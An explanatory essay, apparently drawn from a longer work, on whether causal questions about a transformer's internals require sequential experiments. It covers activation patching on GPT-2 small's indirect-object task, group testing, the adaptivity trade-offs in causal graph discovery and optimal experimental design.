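# Do causal questions about a model's internals require sequential experiments?

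## Interventions on a neural network and the questions they answer

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Its main method is the intervention, in which a researcher sets some part of the network's internal activity to a chosen value while the network processes an input, and records what changes in the output. A single investigation may contain thousands of these experiments, and a person or a program has to choose which ones to run.

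A researcher can choose all the experiments before seeing any results (a fixed battery), or choose at least some of them based on earlier results (sequential, or adaptive, experimentation). Whether causal questions about a network require sequential experiments now matters in practice, because researchers hand much of the work to language models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes systems ranging from one-shot workflows, in which people choose the experiments and a model only interprets the results, to agents that design their own experiments. If each experiment must follow from the last, automated interpretability needs a system that can choose experiments well. Otherwise, an ordinary program can run the same battery on every component and leave the interpretation to the end. The paper calls the analysis of a network's parts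 inherently iterative. This fairly describes how people have worked so far, but it is less clear whether they had to work that way.

### The parts of a transformer

The networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. A stack of layers then adds to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum at each token position the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so one layer can affect another only through the stream.

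Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information from one position to another. For position i, a head computes a weight A_ij for every position j up to and including i, and its output is

h(x)_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

where x_j is the residual stream at position j, and W_V and W_O are matrices of numbers learned in training. The weights A_ij depend on the text and determine where the information comes from; the two matrices determine what the head extracts there and in what form it adds the result to the stream. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and their outputs simply add up. The second part, an MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. After the last layer a final matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities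 for the next token.

Since everything passes through a sum, each component can affect any later one directly, and researchers can draw the network as a graph with an arrow from each component to every later one. GPT-2 small, a frequently studied model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads (12 in each of its 12 layers) and 12 MLP layers. Its graph has about 32,000 connections at the level of detail used in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023). Researchers know these connections from the model's code, without experiments, but they have to discover the circuit, which is the subset of components and connections that accounts for the model's behaviour on a given task. A component here is any part that a researcher can intervene on, whether a head, an MLP layer or something finer such as a learned feature.

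### A task and a way to score it

The natural next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built a set of such prompts from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects, and traced how GPT-2 small completes them. The task suits experiments because the answer is a single token and the experimenter controls everything else in the sentence. More recently, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it as a test case for a different method.

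The usual score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit on 99.3% of them. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" (e to the power 3.56). *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports a lower accuracy, 79.7%, but the 99.3% compares only the two names and leaves out every other word the model might have produced.

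That narrowness is deliberate. A head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change the difference, so the score measures the model's choice between Mary and John, not its general expectation that a name comes next. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this score more than the alternatives, partly because components add to logits, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But an intervention that only lowers the model's confidence in the wrong name also raises the difference, so they advise checking the two logits separately as well.

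### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation replaces a component's contribution with something uninformative, which can be zero, an average or an unrelated value. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists zero, mean, random and resample ablation. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeros, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant. They switched to the component's mean activity over sentences that follow the same template but contain three unrelated names. That average preserves the information that a name appears at a given place, but not which name it is.

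In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a second prompt, saves a component's activity, and inserts it in place of that component's activity in a run on the first prompt. This is more specific than ablation because only the differences between the two prompts can produce an effect. The following steps patch a single head, number 9 in layer 9 (written 9.9; the count starts from zero, so this is the tenth layer).

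The clean prompt is the sentence above. The corrupted prompt is the same sentence with the final name changed so that the right answer becomes "John": "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves the output of head 9.9, then runs it on the corrupted prompt and records the logits. In a third run, the researcher uses the corrupted prompt again but replaces head 9.9's output with the saved one. The other heads in layer 9 are unaffected, and everything later is recomputed from the altered stream. The numbers below are illustrative.

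| Run | Last name in the prompt | Output of head 9.9 | Logit difference (Mary minus John) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | John | its own | +3.5 |
| Corrupted | Mary | its own | −3.5 |
| Patched | Mary | copied from the clean run | −2.1 |

The score is the share of the gap that patching this one head closes: (−2.1 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.2. The model still prefers "John". A score of 0 would mean no effect, a score of 1 would mean full restoration, and a negative score would mean that the head moves the model away from the right answer.

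To cover all 144 heads, a researcher repeats only the third run, for a total of 146 runs per pair of prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023) did this over 500 prompts in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, and counted a head as detected if its average effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. When they changed the last name, as here, the logit difference detected head 9.9 but not 9.6 or 10.0, which also copy the answer to the output. When they instead replaced the first two names with unrelated ones and left the last name alone, they detected all three. But this second version missed the four S-inhibition heads, which steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. The first version had detected three of them. Each pair of prompts reveals only the components that handle what differs between the two prompts. A fixed set of experiments can include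 both versions if the researcher thinks of both beforehand.

Zhang and Nanda also compared changing names with another common way to corrupt a prompt, adding random noise to the vector of the repeated name. On clean prompts, the copying heads gave the indirect object 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise, they divided it almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Neither version of the sentence produces this pattern without noise. The noise had apparently disturbed the mechanism as well as removing the information, and ablation with arbitrary values may do the same.

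Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, by inserting corrupted activity into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions test different things. Inserting clean activity into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while inserting corrupted activity into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it, so a component can pass one test and fail the other.

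### Four kinds of causal question

The sweep over 144 heads answers a localisation question, namely which components or connections matter for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues asked a finer-grained version of this question with path patching, which lets a changed output act only along chosen connections while the other heads keep their original values. When they patched the direct path from each head to the logits, corrupted activity from heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly lowered the logit difference, and corrupted activity from 10.7 or 11.10 greatly raised it. The experiments in such a sweep all have the same form, so a short program can list them. Automated circuit-discovery methods extend the sweep to every connection in the graph.

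Results for single components do not settle the combined effect of changing several together. When Wang and colleagues removed the MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time, the model still did the task well unless the missing layer was the first. When they removed all the MLP layers after the first at once, it could not do the task at all. Attention heads can also mask one another's effects, as when backup heads take over from the main ones. The model's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and testing every combination soon becomes impractical for larger groups.

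A role question is about what a component computes or passes on when it matters. For heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, Wang and colleagues first looked at the attention weights and found an average of 0.59 on the indirect object. They guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, and designed a copy score to test this. They took the residual stream at a name early in the network, passed it through the head's own matrices as if the head attended to nothing else, converted the result into logits, and checked whether the same name was among the top five. The name was in the top five in more than 95% of 1,000 samples for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name mover heads. A battery could now include the copy score for every head, but Wang and colleagues designed it after they suspected copying.

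Interventions can also test a finished explanation. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit of 26 heads by ablating the heads outside it and leaving the MLP layers alone. The logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the original 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. This is limited evidence that the circuit is complete, because a smaller circuit without the backup heads did about as well. A harder test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit is complete, the removal should affect both about equally. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Removing each of ten random subsets, or whole classes of head, revealed no worrying difference. A greedy search, which built each subset one head at a time to widen the gap, found subsets where the circuit and model differed by as much as 3.09, which showed that the circuit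 was missing something the first two samples had not exposed.

Most investigations move through these questions in a rough order. Conmy and colleagues describe a workflow they reconstructed from earlier studies. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, then decide how finely to divide the network. They patch repeatedly to remove the parts that do not matter, then form and test hypotheses about what each remaining part does. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish more broadly between exploratory patching, in which researchers usually patch one component at a time and make small changes to the prompt, and confirmatory patching, in which they patch many components at once over prompts that vary everything the explanation mentions.

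### Differences from laboratory experiments

In the experiments described here, the weights stay frozen, so no run affects a later one. A head ablated in one run is present again in the next. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens*, a tool that lets non-experts try patching in a browser, that each run has access only to the trained weights and the text of the prompt. Much of the intuition that experiments should proceed step by step comes from sciences where studying a subject changes it. A neuroscientist who removes tissue from an animal cannot put it back, and a patient who has taken one drug may respond differently to the next.

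A researcher can repeat an experiment exactly, apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware, and can run thousands side by side on identical copies of the model. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the prompts. An average over 500 sentences about shops and drinks is an estimate for sentences of that kind, and Heimersheim and Nanda caution that patching results do not carry over to prompts outside the set that produced them. Researchers can reduce the sampling error by running more prompts, without waiting for earlier results.

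The order of the experiments doesn't affect their results. Patching head 9.9 today and head 10.0 tomorrow gives the same two scores as patching them in reverse order, or at the same time on two machines. Earlier results can affect a later experiment only by influencing the researcher's decision to run it.

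## What it means for a question to require sequential experiments

### Batteries, rounds and steps

In a fully sequential design, the researcher sees the result of each experiment before choosing the next. Most real investigations fall between this and a fixed battery. The researcher runs a batch of experiments together, then uses the results to choose the next batch. If each batch counts as one round, a fixed battery has one round and a fully sequential design has as many rounds as experiments.

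Choo and Shiragur (2023), in *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery*, study how to learn which variables in a system cause which others, and they count every batch of experiments as a round. Their example is an institute where scientists propose experiments and technicians carry them out. The technicians can run several experiments at once, but every meeting to plan the next batch takes time. Canonne and Gur (2017), in *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing*, count only the batches that depend on earlier answers, so their one round of adaptivity involves two batches. They also define a narrower design, which starts with one large fixed batch and continues with a limited number of single experiments, each chosen based on all earlier results. A sweep over all of a model's heads followed by a few targeted checks is an example of this design.

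The interpretability agent that Haklay and colleagues built also works in rounds. It starts with a fixed batch of results for ten prompts, then makes on average 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds for each component it analyses, or about three calls per round. Some of those calls only look up the position of a word in the prompt. A single run of a small network takes a fraction of a second, while a person or a large language model needs much longer to read a batch of results and decide what to do next, so the number of rounds can matter more here than the number of experiments.

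### Three claims in one word

The claim that a question about a network requires sequential experiments could mean any of three things. The strongest version is that no fixed battery of experiments, however large, can answer the question, although a researcher who chooses the experiments step by step can. A weaker version is that some fixed battery can answer it, but only with far more experiments than a sequential design needs. The third version is that the battery might be small enough to run, but nobody could write it down beforehand, because a researcher would think of some of the experiments only after seeing earlier results.

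These claims need different evidence. The cost claim can mostly be settled by mathematics, and it is true of some problems. Choo and Shiragur note, for instance, that when the causal relations among n variables form a tree, a fixed design can need a number of interventions proportional to n, while a sequential design needs a number proportional only to log n. The listing claim depends on how people and machines come up with hypotheses. Wang and colleagues, for example, thought of the copy score only after they suspected that some heads copy names.

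Haklay and colleagues point out that researchers typically look for patterns across many results and then write targeted prompts to test their hypotheses. This is a reason to believe the listing claim, but it isn't evidence about whether a fixed battery of experiments could obtain the information, and it is little evidence about the resources such a battery would need.

### Running every branch of the strategy

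There is a short argument against the information claim. Suppose a researcher has a strategy that takes d experiments, each with a yes or no result. One can draw this strategy as a decision tree, with the first experiment at the root and two branches leaving it, one for each result. There are then at most two candidates for the second experiment, four for the third, and 2^(d−1) for the last. The whole tree contains at most

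1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(d−1) = 2^d − 1

distinct experiments. The researcher can run all of them at once and store the results, then start at the root, look up the result there, follow the matching branch, and repeat. After d look-ups the researcher has exactly the results that the sequential strategy would have produced, and so reaches the same conclusion.

In a two-step strategy for GPT-2 small, a researcher might first ablate all the heads in layers 0 to 5. If the score falls, the researcher next ablates the heads in layers 0 to 2, and if not, those in layers 6 to 8. Each investigation uses two of these experiments, and a battery of all three covers both possible paths.

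Canonne and Gur describe the bound as well known in property testing, the study of algorithms that judge whether a large object has some property after inspecting only a small part of it. If each experiment has R possible results instead of two, they say that imitating d sequential experiments takes R^d fixed ones. The argument also covers strategies that involve chance, which is useful because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. *Testing of Index-Invariant Properties in the Huge Object Model* (2022) proves this by first fixing the outcomes of all the coin tosses, which leaves an ordinary decision tree. The version with fixed experiments then gives each final answer with the same probability as the sequential original.

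The number of experiments in a strategy's tree grows quickly with its length: up to 1,023 for ten steps, just over a million for twenty, and just over a billion for thirty. The argument therefore refutes the claim that sequential experiments provide information the battery cannot, but not the claim that they require far fewer experiments. If no sequence of interventions would settle a question, the battery will not settle it either.

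### Whether the premises hold for neural networks

The argument relies on a finite list of options, runs that give the same result when repeated, and experiments that do not affect one another.

A logit difference stored in 16 bits can take up to 65,536 values. A strategy that reacted differently to each value could have 65,536 possible second experiments and more than four billion possible third ones. Researchers usually react to something much coarser, such as whether an effect passes the cut-off of two standard deviations that Zhang and Nanda used, which reduces the result to yes or no.

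The possible experiments are harder to list. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are more than 10^65 possible prompts of 14 tokens, about the length of the sentence about Mary and John. The argument against the information claim requires only that this number be finite, but nobody could run that many experiments or even list them. A researcher who wants a usable battery has to know which few prompts to include. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, describes a similar difficulty: nobody knows the full range of functions a neuron might perform, so one cannot simply pick a couple of hypotheses and design an experiment to separate them. In practice, then, this premise fails in the way the listing claim describes.

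Users of commercial language models might doubt repeatability, since the same prompt can get different answers even when the model is set to choose the most probable token every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from an AI company, traces the differences to changes in batch size. A server processes many users' prompts together, and the number of prompts in a batch depends on how busy the server is. Changing the batch size changes the order in which numbers are added, and because computers round after each addition, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits in a large batch than in a small one. Many people instead attribute the differences to the graphics processor doing its work in an unpredictable order, but when the company repeated one large matrix multiplication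 1,000 times on such a processor, the results were identical to the last bit.

A researcher who runs a private copy of the model can keep the batch size constant or use calculations whose results do not depend on it. Reading the logits directly also avoids the randomness of token sampling. A different processor or software version may still change the numbers slightly, which could change an answer from yes to no if the effect is very close to the cut-off.

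Even real noise would have a limited effect on the argument. If the errors are independent from run to run, a stored result is as likely to be wrong as a fresh one, so a researcher who follows the branches through stored results is as likely to reach each conclusion as one who runs the experiments live. A strategy that repeats an experiment to average out the noise needs a stored result for each repetition.

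The premise that fails most often outside computing is that experiments do not affect one another. If a blood sample is large enough for only one test, no battery can include two, and the researcher may have to wait for other results before choosing between them. In such cases the information claim can be true. The premise holds when the weights are frozen, so the only exception is an experiment that trains the network, such as removing a head and continuing training to see whether other heads take over its function. This changes the weights, but a researcher who has saved the originals can reload them before the next experiment or train separate copies in parallel.

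### One important component among 1,024

The tree gives an upper limit, and for some questions a much smaller battery works just as well. The clearest examples come from group testing, which *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) traces to the screening of American conscripts for syphilis in the 1940s. Very few of the men had the disease, so Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood from many of them and testing the mixture. A negative result cleared the whole group. In a neural network, the equivalent of testing a mixed sample is ablating many components together.

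Suppose a network has 1,024 components, numbered 0 to 1,023, and exactly one of them, number 613, matters for some behaviour. The researcher does not know which one it is. Ablating a group of components changes the behaviour if and only if the group contains number 613.

Binary search finds the target in ten steps. The researcher ablates components 0 to 511 and sees no effect, so the target must be in the upper half. Ablating 512 to 767 has an effect, as does ablating 512 to 639, but ablating 512 to 575 does not. Each step halves the number of candidates, and after the tenth only 613 remains. *Rates of adaptive group testing in the linear regime* (2019) uses the same procedure for any set whose size is a power of two and that contains at least one target item.

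To turn this search into a fixed battery by the decision-tree argument, the researcher tests every group that the search might have reached. There are 1,023 such groups, including 512 single components at the last level of the tree. The fixed battery saves no experiments over ablating the components one at a time, which also takes 1,023 because the result for the last component follows by elimination.

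A far better fixed battery uses ten experiments, based on each component's number written as ten binary digits. Component 613, for example, is 1001100101. The first experiment ablates all the components whose first digit is 1, the second ablates all those whose second digit is 1, and so on. If an experiment has an effect, the important component has a 1 in that place; otherwise it has a 0. The ten results together give the important component's number, which is 1001100101 if that component is 613. No experiment depends on another's result, so the researcher can run all ten at once.

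Binary search finds the same ten digits in the same order. Its second step determines the second digit by testing only the half of the components not yet ruled out, whereas the fixed design tests that digit across all 1,024. The earlier results narrow the group being tested but don't change what the researcher learns, so working in sequence saves no experiments here.

| Design | Experiments | Rounds | Most components ablated at once |
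|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 10 | 10 | 512 |
| Every branch of the binary search | 1,023 | 1 | 512 |
| Each component separately, except the last | 1,023 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 groups of 32, then each member of the affected group | 64 | 2 | 32 |
| Groups by binary digit | 10 | 1 | 512 |

The two-round design in the table is Dorfman's. No design, sequential or not, can guarantee the answer with fewer than ten yes/no experiments. As Aldridge and colleagues explain, T such experiments have only 2^T possible patterns of results, and each candidate answer needs its own pattern. Nine experiments give 512 patterns, too few for 1,024 candidates.

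All this depends on there being exactly one important component. Suppose that component 10, which is 0000001010 in binary, also matters. A digit group now shows an effect if it contains either component, so the fixed design's results give 1001101111, or 623, which is a component that has no effect. Binary search would have found component 10, and a second search that left out component 10 would have found 613.

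A larger fixed battery can detect the mistake. Aldridge and colleagues describe a scheme that adds, for each digit, a second group containing all the components with a 0 in that place, making 20 experiments for 1,024 components. A single important component always produces effects in exactly ten of the 20 groups, whereas components 613 and 10 together produce effects in 17. If no group produces an effect, no component matters, a case that the ten-experiment version cannot distinguish from component 0 being the important one. Detecting that several components are important does not identify them, so the full scheme repeats the 20 groups on many random selections of components, in the hope that each important component will be the only important one in at least one selection.

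The other assumption is less realistic. Few networks would work normally with half of their components missing, whichever half it was. GPT-2 small could still do the name task when Wang and colleagues removed any one of its later MLP layers, but it failed when they removed all of them. Ablating any of the digit groups would then have an effect, so the results would not show which component matters. Binary search has the same problem in its first few steps, but its groups shrink to 256, 128 and eventually a single component, while every digit group contains 512. An important component with a backup creates the opposite problem, because ablating it alone may have no effect.

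### Sequence without an agent

Experiments that run one after another are not necessarily sequential in the sense used here. A program that patches head 0.0, then 0.1, and so on up to 11.11 runs a fixed set of experiments, and would produce the same results in any other order. If the program stops at the first head with a large effect, earlier results determine which experiments it runs, but only by leaving some out, so the full loop would have found everything the shorter one did.

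A researcher can also run all the experiments at once and then read the results step by step. Aldridge and colleagues separate the design of a fixed set of tests from the decoding of its results. In one version of GROTESQUE, a method they survey, all the tests are fixed beforehand, but the decoding program selects which results to read as it goes and leaves some unread. Someone who patches all 144 heads and then browses the scores, moving from one surprising head to the next, is doing something similar, because every experiment was chosen before the browsing began.

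Choosing experiments based on earlier results doesn't require intelligence, because a written rule can do it. Binary search takes a few lines of code. Wang and colleagues used a greedy search to look for gaps in their circuit. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* recommends feature visualisation, which starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to make a chosen neuron respond more strongly, so each new image depends on how the network responded to the last. Computerised exams that set a harder question after a correct answer also follow a formula.

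A trained policy, a program that has learned from many earlier investigations which experiment tends to be useful next, could replace the written rule. So could a language model. In each round, the agent that Haklay and colleagues built examines the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and proposes the next experiments with a reason for each. A separate program then runs them. A person does much the same, more slowly. All of these choose experiments sequentially, so showing that a question needs sequential experiments does not show which of them it needs.

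An autonomous investigation can also be non-sequential. A language model could write a full list of experiments on a component, and a researcher could run them all before giving the model the results to interpret. The model would design every experiment, but no result would influence the design of another experiment.

If an agent is compared with a system that receives results from fixed experiments chosen by people, the two differ both in who chose the experiments and in whether earlier results guided the choice. The agent might do better because it chose better experiments, which it could have listed at the start. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could also test the same agent with the same number of experiments, but require it to choose them all before seeing any result.

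## How many experiments sequential choice saves

A fixed battery can match any sequential strategy, but it may need many more experiments. Mathematicians have calculated the increase for several idealised problems, and it ranges from none to a factor of about fifty for a system of a thousand parts. The increase depends on what the researcher wants to know, how much of the system one experiment may change, and whether a small chance of error is acceptable.

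### Ten important components among 1,024

With a single important component among 1,024, ten fixed experiments do as well as ten sequential ones. The two kinds of design come apart when several components matter. Let k of the n components be important, and suppose again that ablating a group changes the behaviour if and only if the group contains at least one of them. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k components from n, and each needs its own pattern of yes/no results, so a design that always finds the right set needs

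T ≥ log₂ C(n, k)

experiments, whether or not it is sequential. For ten important components among 1,024, that is 79.

Sequential designs come close to this limit. Aldridge and colleagues describe a simplified version of a method by Hwang. The researcher divides the components into k groups of equal size, so that each contains one important component on average, and ablates each group in turn. If ablating a group has no effect, that one experiment clears all its members. If it has an effect, the researcher repeatedly halves the group to find an important component, sets that component aside and tests the rest of the group again. Starting with the whole network would waste experiments, because a very large group almost certainly contains an important component, so the researcher would learn little from testing it. *Small-Error Cascaded Group Testing* (McMorrow, Karamchandani and Jaggi, 2026)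 puts the total for Hwang's version at log₂ C(n, k) + k experiments, or about 88 here.

A fixed design that must be right every time needs many more experiments. To clear an unimportant component directly, it must test that component in a group with no important ones, and it must include such a group for every unimportant component and every possible set of ten important ones. Aldridge and colleagues show that such a design needs at least about 0.864(k + 1)² experiments, or n if that is smaller. For k = 10, this is 105 experiments. The bound grows with the square of k, whereas the sequential total grows roughly in proportion to k. A fixed design could in principle identify the important set without clearing every component directly, but the number of experiments would still grow at the same rate.

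One design with this property comes from a family that Kautz and Singleton built from Reed–Solomon error-correcting codes. Each component gets a list of eleven numbers from 0 to 31, chosen so that any two components' lists match in at most one place. Each experiment ablates all the components that have a given number in a given place, which makes 11 × 32 = 352 experiments on 32 components each. An unimportant component belongs to eleven of these groups and shares at most one of them with each of the ten important components, so at least one of its groups contains no important component. Ablating that group has no effect, which rules the component out. The components that are never ruled out are the important ones.

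Requiring certainty accounts for most of the extra experiments. As Aldridge and colleagues explain, following Gilbert and others, a guarantee of no error protects against an opponent who sees the design first and then picks the ten components it handles worst. If the ten are more like a random selection, random groups work well. Suppose each experiment includes each component with probability 1/11. The most likely mistake is to confuse the true set with one that has a single wrong member, and there are 10 × 1,014 = 10,140 such sets. A random experiment rules out any particular one with probability 0.07, so after 170 experiments each has about a 4-in-a-million chance of still fitting the results. The total chance of error, summed over all possible mistakes, is below 5%.

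| Design | Chance of error | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any design | none | 79 |
| Sequential (Hwang) | none | about 88 |
| Fixed, eleven labels per component | none | 352 |
| Fixed, random groups | under 5% | 170 |

The 170 experiments determine the answer, but finding the set of ten components that fits the results can take a lot of computing. A simpler method rules out every component that appears in a group with no effect, but it needs 278 random groups to be equally reliable.

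The gap between 170 and 88 shrinks further in larger systems. Aldridge and colleagues report that if k grows no faster than about n^0.409, the best fixed designs with a vanishing chance of error need as many experiments as sequential ones, apart from terms that become negligible as n grows. For n = 1,024, n^0.409 is about 17 important components. For larger k, a second round closes the gap as long as the important components remain a vanishing fraction of the total. The first round produces a list with a few mistakes, and the second tests each listed component separately while searching the rest for important ones that the first round missed. Four rounds need the same number of experiments on average and make no errors.

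When a constant fraction of the components is important, sequential designs can beat testing every component separately, but no fixed design can, even if it is allowed a small chance of error. The methods in *Rates of adaptive group testing in the linear regime* obtain more than 0.9 bits of information per experiment, out of a possible 1. If one component in ten is important, the researcher needs about 0.47 bits for each component, important or not, so a sequential search takes roughly half as many experiments as there are components.

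Attention heads in GPT-2 small fall into this dense range. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the name task includes 26 of the model's 144 heads. Even a researcher who already knew there were 26 would need at least 95 yes/no experiments to identify them, compared with 144 to test every head. Sequential choice could therefore save at most about a third of the experiments in a sweep that already takes little compute. It can reduce the number of experiments tenfold or more only when there are many components and very few of them matter, as with a large collection of learned features.

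### Finding which way the arrows point

The largest proven savings come from causal graph discovery. In a causal graph, each node is a variable, and a line joins two nodes when one directly affects the other. Observing the system shows where the lines are and the direction of some of them. To find the remaining directions, the researcher has to intervene. Forcing a node to a chosen value changes the neighbours it affects but not the neighbours that affect it, so each intervention shows the direction of every line at that node. The researcher can then deduce the direction of some lines elsewhere in the graph.

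Choo and Shiragur assume, as is standard in this field, that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones, that any statistical independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph, and that each intervention yields unlimited data.

A search can be measured against the verification number, which is the smallest number of interventions that would confirm the correct graph for someone who had already guessed it. No search can use fewer. Suppose the nodes form a path, each joined to the next, and observation has given no directions. Observation would have revealed any node with arrows coming in from both sides, so there is no such node. The arrows must then all lead away from a single source, and only its position is unknown. Someone who guesses the source correctly can confirm it by intervening on that node alone, because its neighbours will respond and the remaining arrows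 follow from the fact that no node can have two arrows pointing into it. The verification number of a path is therefore 1, however long the path is.

Finding the source takes longer. In a sequential search, the experimenter intervenes on the middle node, sees from the direction of the arrows which side the source is on, and repeats the step on that half. A fixed design has to include an intervention on at least one end of every line, because if neither end is touched, the experiments can't show which of the line's two nodes is the source. Intervening on every second node does this with the fewest interventions.

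With two rounds, the researcher first intervenes on about √n evenly spaced nodes. The arrows at these nodes point away from the source, so they show which stretch between two of them contains it. The second round deals with the nodes in that stretch, of which there are again about √n. With r rounds, each round before the last cuts the remaining stretch by a factor of about n^(1/r). Choo and Shiragur extend the method from paths to all graphs, and prove that r rounds need at most about

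min(r, log₂ n) × n^(1/min(r, log₂ n))

times the verification number, ignoring constant factors.

They also prove that no method can improve on this in the worst case. If a round intervenes on L nodes of an n-node path, it leaves some stretch of at least about n/(L + 1) nodes untouched, and the source might be in it. In the worst case, the source is always in the longest remaining stretch, so the researcher needs the full number of rounds.

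The table applies the formula to a path of 1,024 nodes. The formula ignores constants, so the last column gives the exact number of interventions the best design needs in the worst case.

| Rounds | Formula | Exact number for the path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 2 | 64 | 44 |
| 3 | 30 | 22 |
| 5 | 20 | 13 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 |

The exact design for two rounds first intervenes on 22 nodes, which leaves stretches of at most 44 nodes, and then intervenes on every second node of the stretch that contains the source. By the exact count, going from one round to ten saves 502 interventions, 468 of which come from adding the second round.

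A similar trade-off holds for the more general problem of using tests to find the true hypothesis among s candidates. In *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover*, Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan (2021) prove that a search in r rounds needs at most about s^(1/r) times as many tests as a fully sequential search, apart from logarithmic factors, and that some problems require nearly that many. *Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity* (2018) had proved a trade-off of the same form for a related problem with independent tests. In experiments with about 400 hypotheses from real data and 10,000 artificial ones, Ghuge and colleagues found that about six rounds did as well as a fully sequential search. Their rounds are slightly more flexible than a batch, because the researcher works down a fixed list of tests and may stop partway if a stopping rule is met.

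The large gap in graph discovery depends on intervening on one node at a time. If a single experiment can set many nodes at once, each to its own independent value, then setting every second node of the path reveals the direction of every line, because each line has exactly one end set. Sequential choice then saves no experiments. For a graph of 1,024 nodes in which every pair is joined, ten fixed experiments are enough, using the binary-digit groups from the 1,024-component example. Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu (2024), in *Sample Efficient Bayesian Learning of Causal Graphs from Interventions*, cite a result by Eberhardt that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed is proportional to log n for n nodes when each intervention sets half of them, whether the search is sequential or not.

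### Results that cannot improve the plan

In some problems a researcher gains nothing from sequential choice because the results carry no information about which experiment to run next. The standard example is a linear model with Gaussian noise. Each component has an unknown effect on the score, the effects of ablating several components add up, and every measurement contains bell-shaped noise of known variance. Before the experiments, the researcher's beliefs about the effects also follow a bell curve, with covariance matrix Σ. (The matrix lists how uncertain each effect is and how the uncertainties are related.) After the experiments, as *Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) sets out, the matrix becomes

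Σ_after = (Σ⁻¹ + AᵀΓ⁻¹A)⁻¹

where A records which components each experiment ablated and Γ contains the noise variances. The measured scores do not appear in the formula. They change the estimate of each effect, but not how uncertain that estimate is.

For a single component, if the initial variance is 1 and each prompt adds noise of variance 4, the formula gives a variance of 1/(1 + 12/4) = 0.25 after 12 prompts, whether the average effect came out as 0.1 or as 3. A researcher who wants the smallest uncertainty can therefore compare all the designs and choose the best one before running any experiments. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) adds that choosing the best next experiment after each observation leads, in the long run, to the same design as planning the whole batch.

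This depends on knowing the noise and the form of the statistical model. According to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, results become useful for planning once the researcher also has to estimate the variances and correlations that the simple case assumes are known. A wrong model is a more serious problem. In the linear case, the method picks the same experiments whether or not the effects add up, so the plan doesn't adjust when two components interact. Transformers satisfy the linear assumption only partly. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their direct contributions to a logit roughly add up, but later components respond to whatever an ablation changed. For instance, adding up small separate effects would not predict that GPT-2 small fails the name task without its later MLP layers.

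### Spending more prompts on promising components

The argument from the linear model also assumes that the researcher wants to know every effect equally well. Often the aim is to find the largest effects, and then early results help in choosing later experiments, even if the noise is Gaussian with known variance. The researcher can stop measuring components whose effects are clearly near zero and use the remaining experiments on those nearly tied for the largest effect.

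Successive halving is a simple way to use this. Karnin and colleagues proposed it in 2013 for choosing the best of several options from noisy measurements, and *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) gives the rule in a general form. With n candidates, the researcher divides a fixed total budget equally among log₂ n stages. In each stage, the researcher measures every remaining candidate the same number of times, then drops the worse half.

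Suppose a the budget for testing 1,024 components is 102,400 measurements, where one measurement means ablating one component on one prompt. A sequential design can divide these into ten stages of 10,240 measurements and drop half the components after each stage. Each component gets 10 prompts in the first stage, each of the remaining 512 gets 20 in the second, and the last two get 5,120 each in the tenth. Each of the last two gets 10,230 prompts in total, whereas a fixed design that treats all the components alike would give each one 100.

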